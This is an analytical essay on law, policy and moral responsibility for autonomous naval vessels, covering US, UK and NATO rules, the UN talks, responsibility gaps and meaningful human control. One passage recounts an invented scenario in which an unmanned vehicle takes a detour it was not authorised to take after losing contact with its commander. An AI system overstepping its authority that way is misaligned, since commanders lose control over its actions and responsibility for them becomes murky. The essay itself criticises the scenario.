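The January 2023 text of the directive seems to be the latest public version, but it may be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December. An officer should still ask a legal adviser whether anything has replaced the 2023 text, because the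 Pentagon could tell the committees of a change without publicizing it.

The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable at every level. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading of this definition would rule out the silent patrol, since nobody can monitor or correct the vessel. The Pentagon could accept an onboard run-time monitor as the means of correction, but a new directive ought to state explicitly whether that is enough.

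The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stricter rules in the draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgement requires. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses.

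An armed vessel on a long patrol without a communications link would find it difficult to meet a requirement for supervision and intervention. If the requirement became law in that form, the vessel might have to disarm when contact ended. Yet the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the committee largely endorsed its embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected, although that year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds.

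### British and NATO policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". US policy contains no such prohibition and relies on senior approval. The practical difference may be small, because "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the US term "appropriate". British officials also accept that limits people set beforehand can count as human involvement.

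The countries differ more clearly in their treaty obligations and internal rules. Additional Protocol I requires Britain to review its weapons, while the United States does so under national policy that a future administration could change. Britain's JSP 936 covers military AI in general, including the unarmed vessels that the US directive leaves out. The US directive has the advantage of specifying which officials must approve an autonomous weapon and when.

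NATO has no comparable approval process, because its members own the weapons and review them themselves. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for military AI, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. As with the American memorandum, it is unclear how a navy would apply this to a vessel it cannot contact.

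These differences matter when allies share vessels. If a British frigate takes over an armed American vessel after its parent ship sinks, the British officer cannot rely on American permission to attack alone, because that permission may rest on a legal review Britain has never seen. The officer could still use the vessel as a sensor with its weapons locked.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 states failed to agree to negotiate one. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that diplomats doubted whether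 an agreement was possible.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, which requires people to keep effective control over the use of force and moral responsibility for it.

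The wording weakened over the final night. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, supporters of a treaty first gave up the promise of a binding protocol. At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those terms as well, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold favours binding rules and considers the outcome a failure. The change of verb mattered because a mandate to negotiate would have committed states to bargaining over rules, while "elaborate" allows them merely to restate existing law.

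Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not written for automated decisions about targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The *Defense Primer* lists only about 30 countries as calling for a complete ban. A binding instrument could instead permit some autonomous weapons and regulate them.

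The minelayer example partly supports both sides. Existing law already applies to the attack, and an officer who ignored the base rate of false identifications could break it. The United States also argued reasonably in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can be more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk. But existing rules do not specify how long a permission may last, how large an area it may cover, or whether a person must be able to withdraw it. A treaty could set such limits instead of leaving each state to choose its own.

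A binding protocol would still apply only to states that accepted it. Løvold concludes that supporters should now pursue rules outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s and produced a strong treaty that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might restrain many smaller navies but leave the largest fleets of unmanned vessels governed only by national policy.

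## Who is responsible when the machine does harm

Suppose the vessel in the strait runs down a fishing boat on its second night and two people drown. A commanding officer answers for everything the ship does, so an inquiry would start with the frigate's captain, who was out of contact. But the captain could have to answer for the deaths without being guilty of them. Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, quotes the journalist Vermont Royster, who wrote that the accounting that navies demand of their officers "can absolve as well as condemn".

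Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, makes the same distinction in general terms. People are answerable for a decision if they are in a position to explain and justify it, and accountable if they deserve praise or blame for it. The captain is always answerable, but accountability depends on what the captain knew and could have done.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

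| Kind | What the officer must have known or been able to do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability for the officer's own conduct | Intended the harm, or neglected a duty that a careful officer would have carried out | A court-martial and prison |
| Command responsibility for subordinates' war crimes | Knew or should have known of the crimes, and could have acted to prevent or punish them | A war crimes trial |
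| Administrative punishment | Often nothing specific, because superiors need only lose confidence in the officer | Loss of command and the end of a career |
| Moral blame | Understood the risk, or should have, and had a real alternative | Other people's condemnation, and the officer's own guilt |

Pyle, a US Navy lawyer, describes three ways a court-martial could convict an officer over the use of a machine. An officer who orders an unlawful attack is guilty whether the attack uses a machine or a gun. An officer could be guilty of dereliction of duty for launching a vehicle among fishing boats without understanding how likely it was to misidentify them. An officer whose carelessness kills someone can be charged with negligent homicide. Because service members routinely handle weapons, explosives and aircraft, military courts can convict them of a killing for simple carelessness, while civilian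 courts generally require more.

Military courts have been more lenient with commanders when the careless person was a subordinate. In one Army case, a driver's negligence killed six soldiers. A review board overturned the senior passenger's conviction, ruling that commanders are responsible only if they actually know that a subordinate is being criminally negligent. An officer who has lost contact with a vessel cannot know what it is doing wrong, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what the officer did before launch.

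Command responsibility covers only war crimes that subordinates commit. The best-known case is General Tomoyuki Yamashita's, whose troops killed an estimated 35,000 civilians in the Philippines during the Second World War. The US Supreme Court let his conviction stand in 1946, holding that he had a duty to take the measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, covers commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes.

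This doctrine does not fit machines well. Software has no criminal intent, so when it attacks a lifeboat, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to have prevented. Pyle thinks the doctrine is unlikely to be extended to machines soon. The worst cases may not require an extension, because an officer who learns that a vessel has fired on a lifeboat and sends it out again unchanged can be prosecuted for that decision.

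### The Fitzgerald collision

Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was crossing shipping lanes near Japan while its captain slept. Under the COLREGs, it had to keep clear of three approaching vessels. The two officers in charge on the bridge misidentified one of them, the *ACX Crystal*, and decided not to change course. They realised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors.

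The more senior of the two, the officer of the deck, had not turned the ship or sounded the danger signal. Navy procedures also required that officer to call the captain, who would then have had a chance to intervene. The Navy nevertheless relieved the captain of command and charged him with offences including dereliction and negligent homicide. It also relieved commanders at three higher levels. It eventually dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance and relied on administrative measures.

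Pyle uses the case to argue that the existing rules can cover autonomous systems. If the Navy can hold a captain responsible for an officer who broke the rules, it can also hold the captain responsible when an approved automatic system misidentifies the *Crystal* and holds its course. She adds that the captain has less excuse for being surprised by a machine, because it responds consistently as its programmers intended, while people have moods and get distracted.

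A machine can make errors that no human lookout would. A recognition program may handle 5,000 crossings correctly and then miss a ship because of its unusual paint scheme. A captain can train an officer, ask what he or she is thinking and take a weak one off the night watch, but software arrives finished, and every vessel in the squadron may have the same fault.

### When the officer followed every procedure

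Suppose the frigate's captain read the test report, kept the vessel within the conditions it covered, rehearsed the orders and loaded the approved software. The vessel still ran down the fishing boat because of a fault no reasonable test would have found.

None of the criminal charges fits, because the captain intended no harm and neglected no duty. Pyle largely accepts this, writing that a prosecutor will almost certainly have to prove more than the machine's mistake, and that commanders should not be liable for predictable failures within the risks that society has accepted. Even in the *Fitzgerald* case, the dereliction charge concerned the captain's own conduct, such as whether he had approved an adequate list of watchkeepers. The existing rules can therefore deal with harm done by a machine, but in this case they do so by clearing the captain.

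The harder cases will depend on how much the captain ought to have known. Pyle cites the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law of cyber warfare, as a guide. Under it, commanders must understand as much as a reasonable commander at their level would, but they don't need deep technical knowledge and may rely to some extent on their subordinates' expertise. For the vessel in the strait, the captain would probably need to know that rain degrades its radar, but not how its neural network represents a trawler.

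If the captain is not to blame, Pyle suggests that the programmer or whoever set the programming requirements may be. But a court-martial generally has no power over a supplier's civilian staff, and they may have been careful too. If they were, the deaths were an accident, as they would be if a ship had struck an uncharted rock. A navy can fairly call the deaths an accident only if it looked hard for the fault, since otherwise it could make more failures "unforeseeable" by testing less.

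The naval rule is most likely to be unjust in administrative punishment. Suppose officers order 1,000 patrols, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious failure that no precaution would prevent. If the navy removes an officer from command after every failure, about five will lose their commands for doing exactly what the others did. The others would learn only to leave the vehicle aboard.

Leaving machines unused can also cause harm. Pyle recalls that 37 sailors died in an attack on the frigate USS *Stark* during the Iran-Iraq War. An automated weapon aboard might have stopped the attack, but the captain had not activated it. A year later the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's automated systems had correctly assessed it as civilian. If a navy punishes captains only for relying on machines, it gives them a reason to switch the machines off. It would be fairer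 to investigate every serious failure and relieve an officer only after identifying a decision the officer should have made differently.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers see a more fundamental problem than unfair punishment. In 2004, Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

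Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that a particular accident may be nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. One reply is that a government can explain a death and compensate the family without finding anyone guilty. That would meet part of the relatives' claim, but would hardly satisfy them if the killing looked deliberate.

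Sparrow then argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they disclosed that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the people who use it accept that risk. And the more a machine learns from experience, the less its makers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The comparison is too generous to the makers, who set the machine's objectives and sell it to a navy. A company that releases a weapon whose behaviour it cannot keep within limits is responsible for releasing it.

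The commanding officer is the obvious alternative. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target and stays responsible for them. Sparrow agrees that existing autonomous weapons are similar, but he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the officer for its choices. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

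Several writers reply that the officer or the organisation can still be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person accept responsibility in advance in return for the prestige of an office, much as naval captains already do. That person can then be required to explain what happened and perhaps lose their command, but agreeing beforehand to take the blame does not make anyone guilty of a killing. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility. This describes most real decisions better than a search for one culprit, but each person in a long chain may end up with too little responsibility to matter.

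The child soldier comparison can also be used against Sparrow. Most people would blame a commander for sending children into battle, whatever the children then did. An officer could similarly be to blame for sending a machine that nobody can control. But anyone who replies this way concedes much of Sparrow's case, because the officer is then to blame only if sending the machine was wrong.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that moves us, so damaging or deleting software would not count as punishment. If a machine could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it instead of a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

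Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* disagrees, arguing that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The responsibility gap is smaller for the vessel in the strait than for the aircraft in Sparrow's example. The vessel follows written orders, and if its software mistakes a ferry for a minelayer, it has made a recognition error, not a decision to kill civilians. Sparrow's argument applies more strongly to AI that sets its own intermediate goals, which is much more realistic now than in 2007.

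### Blame for the nearest person

The opposite danger is that the human closest to an automated system too readily takes the blame for its failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, however, whereas this blame harms the operator and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline attributed the accident mainly to human error, although the operators had made a reasonable inference from a misleading display.

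In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people aboard died. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

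Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot has failed. A navy could easily write a similar standard for an unmanned vessel that alerts its operator 30 seconds before a collision.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. The first explanation to come out seems to greatly affect who or what gets blamed.

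Under the naval rule, unlike in a moral crumple zone, a captain accepts responsibility openly and has wide authority in return. With an unmanned vessel, some of that authority has moved to the people who buy, test and update the software, but the captain is still held responsible. An inquiry into the fishing boat should therefore examine the supplier's contract and the test report as well as the captain's orders. Competing explanations of the Patriot shootdowns ranged from the crews' habits to faulty equipment, which shows how much an inquiry's findings depend on what investigators examine.

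### Control without a hand on the wheel

Many governments and campaigners want to prevent both problems by keeping weapons under meaningful human control. The phrase is vague, much like the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They borrow from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control their actions if they can recognise and respond to reasons.

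Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Kozlovski explains that the system here includes people, rules and procedures as well as the machine. A ceasefire, for example, is a strong reason to end a patrol. If the vessel cannot learn of one, it fails the condition. A receiver for recall orders from shore would help the vessel to meet it.

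Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it. A navy cannot meet this condition just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Calling the safety driver responsible would not satisfy tracing unless the driver had suitable training and a practical chance to act on that responsibility. Proponents deliberately leave open how much a person must understand, because the level required for a surgical robot differs from that for a warship.

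Neither condition requires a live link to the vessel. An officer who understands the vessel and writes orders that cover the likely changes could keep meaningful control while it patrols out of contact, at least on a short patrol where conditions change little. The definition is therefore more useful at sea than the phrase "meaningful control" suggests.

Reasons do not always favour one action. Suppose the vessel finds survivors in the water. A radio call might save them, but it might also reveal the frigate and endanger 200 sailors. Good officers could disagree about what to do. If the software picks one option, it has not ignored any reason, but the reasons do not explain its choice, and the officer cannot fully justify it afterwards. Kozlovski argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. The best remedy is for the officer to make foreseeable choices of this kind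 before launch and include them in the machine-readable orders.

### Why control is hard to keep at sea

*The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) argues that meaningful human control is unworkable for some maritime systems. The paper uses a stricter meaning of the term, in which a person must be close enough to individual decisions to be genuinely responsible for them. That person must be involved in the decisions and have the expertise to judge them.

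An operator who lacks time or knowledge may approve whatever the system proposes, and a competent one may still defer to it because of automation bias. Limited communication adds to the problem, because bandwidth at sea is low and underwater vehicles have to rely on cables or sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so sending a question to a vehicle 15 kilometres away and getting an answer takes about 20 seconds. A torpedo at 50 knots covers about 500 metres in that time. Remote operators also cannot feel or hear what a crew on board would, such as an unusual vibration.

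Albrecht and colleagues think the conflict would remain even with perfect communication. Navies use autonomous systems to remove people from danger and to act faster than people can. Operators can't properly check every decision without giving up much of that speed. Sparrow expected the same pressure for speed to push people out of decisions to fire.

They conclude that where responsibility is essential, as with weapons, people should use AI to support human decisions instead of letting it act alone. Where the ethical stakes are lower and tests have demonstrated safety, other safeguards can be enough. This is a sensible default, but dividing weapons from everything else is too simple, since the vessel that drowned two people was unarmed. Their critique is also much weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, under which the officer can exercise control before launch.

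### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command as an alternative to control and illustrate it with an invented story. A commander under fire uses an unmanned ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly hidden one. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

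A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour on learning of it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

The vehicle exceeded its authority by taking the detour and received approval only once the detour was going well. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the quality that a good subordinate shows when orders no longer fit, and it might be. But if the vehicle had driven into an ambush, the commander would have had to answer for a route they had not approved. A vehicle that is allowed to set aside one limit for the sake of the mission might also set aside the limit around foreign waters. The commander could have avoided the problem by stating in advance what the vehicle should do if it could not get an answer.

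Hepworth and colleagues also draw more from their story than fiction can support. They raise the earlier "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative to a yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, but they rely heavily on a vehicle that they designed to succeed. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet measured or even defined a machine's understanding of a mission. Their proposal is meant to work when links fail, yet they list communication between commander and robot as a basic requirement, and their vehicle reports throughout the trip.

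The version Devitt proposed in 2023 seems better suited to the silent patrol. It draws on the advance directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to speak. The commander authorises specific, limited actions for a range of situations, so an inquiry can compare what the machine did with what a person approved. This is less flexible, but it makes responsibility easier to trace.

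### Whether "trust" is the right word

People who trust each other usually expect goodwill as well as competence. A captain would feel betrayed by a lieutenant who abandoned a patrol to go home early. If a faulty fuel sensor made a vessel return early, the captain might be furious, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed by the sensor.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies of autonomous weapons and describes a choice between treating the weapon as a tool, which needs only to be reliable and predictable to be trusted, and treating it as a moral agent, which has to meet a higher standard. Hepworth and colleagues treat their machines as teammates but prefer to speak of "functional confidence" in them.

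There is a good case for keeping the word "trust". Trust in machines, as researchers measure it, does not imply that a machine has goodwill, and it helps predict how people use machines. Replacing the word with "confidence" would not prevent misunderstandings, since people can be overconfident in a machine just as they can trust it too much.

The risk is that soldiers will again hold moral expectations of the machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming. Soldiers might decide that it had bonded with the sergeant and treat it like a military dog. They might then expect it to stay with the sergeant under fire, although nothing in its design makes that likely.

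Moral trust belongs with the people behind the machine. A supplier who hides a failed test betrays the captain in the full moral sense. Cools and Maathuis warn that autonomous weapons need clear accountability to avoid "organised irresponsibility". Talk of trusting the machine could make this problem worse if it draws attention away from the people who built and approved the machine.

### Whether a machine should decide to kill

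Some people would object to letting a machine decide to kill even if it were reliable and everyone knew who was responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this objection separately from worries about accuracy and accountability, and name the Holy See among those who hold that such a decision is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine. Critics often base the objection on dignity. A person who decides to kill can recognise the target as a human being with a life to lose, while software only matches sensor data to a pattern.

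A person can also hold fire out of compassion. Pyle describes a child in a garden who points a realistic toy gun at a military aircraft. A human gunner might hesitate and save the child. If the gun were real, the same hesitation might get the crew killed. Even so, defenders of the objection think a decision to kill should at least leave room for mercy.

The main reply is that the people who die matter more than how the decision was made. Suppose human crews wrongly sink three civilian ships in every 1,000 attacks and a machine wrongly sinks one. Keeping the decision with humans would then mean losing two more ships and the people aboard them, who have dignity too. Existing weapons are hardly more respectful, since a torpedo does not recognise anyone's humanity and its crew may never see the people it kills. Although Sparrow is a leading critic of autonomous weapons, he argues in *Robots and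 respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in at least some settings.

A person chooses a torpedo's target, so the comparison with an unmanned vessel holds only when a person also chooses the vessel's target. An officer who orders the vessel to sink one identified minelayer has decided to kill its crew, and the vessel carries out that decision. If the orders cover any ship that the software classifies as hostile, the officer has approved only a category, and no person has decided that the sailors on a particular ship should die. The objection that no person decided to kill is strong in that case, stronger for a weapon that selects individual people, and very weak for a gun that shoots down missiles.

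Someone who thinks delegating the choice is always wrong will accept the two extra ships rather than delegate it, while someone who considers delegation one serious harm among others will want to know how many lives the machine would save. These figures are invented, and nobody should assume a real advantage of that size until realistic tests have shown it, including tests against an enemy trying to deceive the machine.
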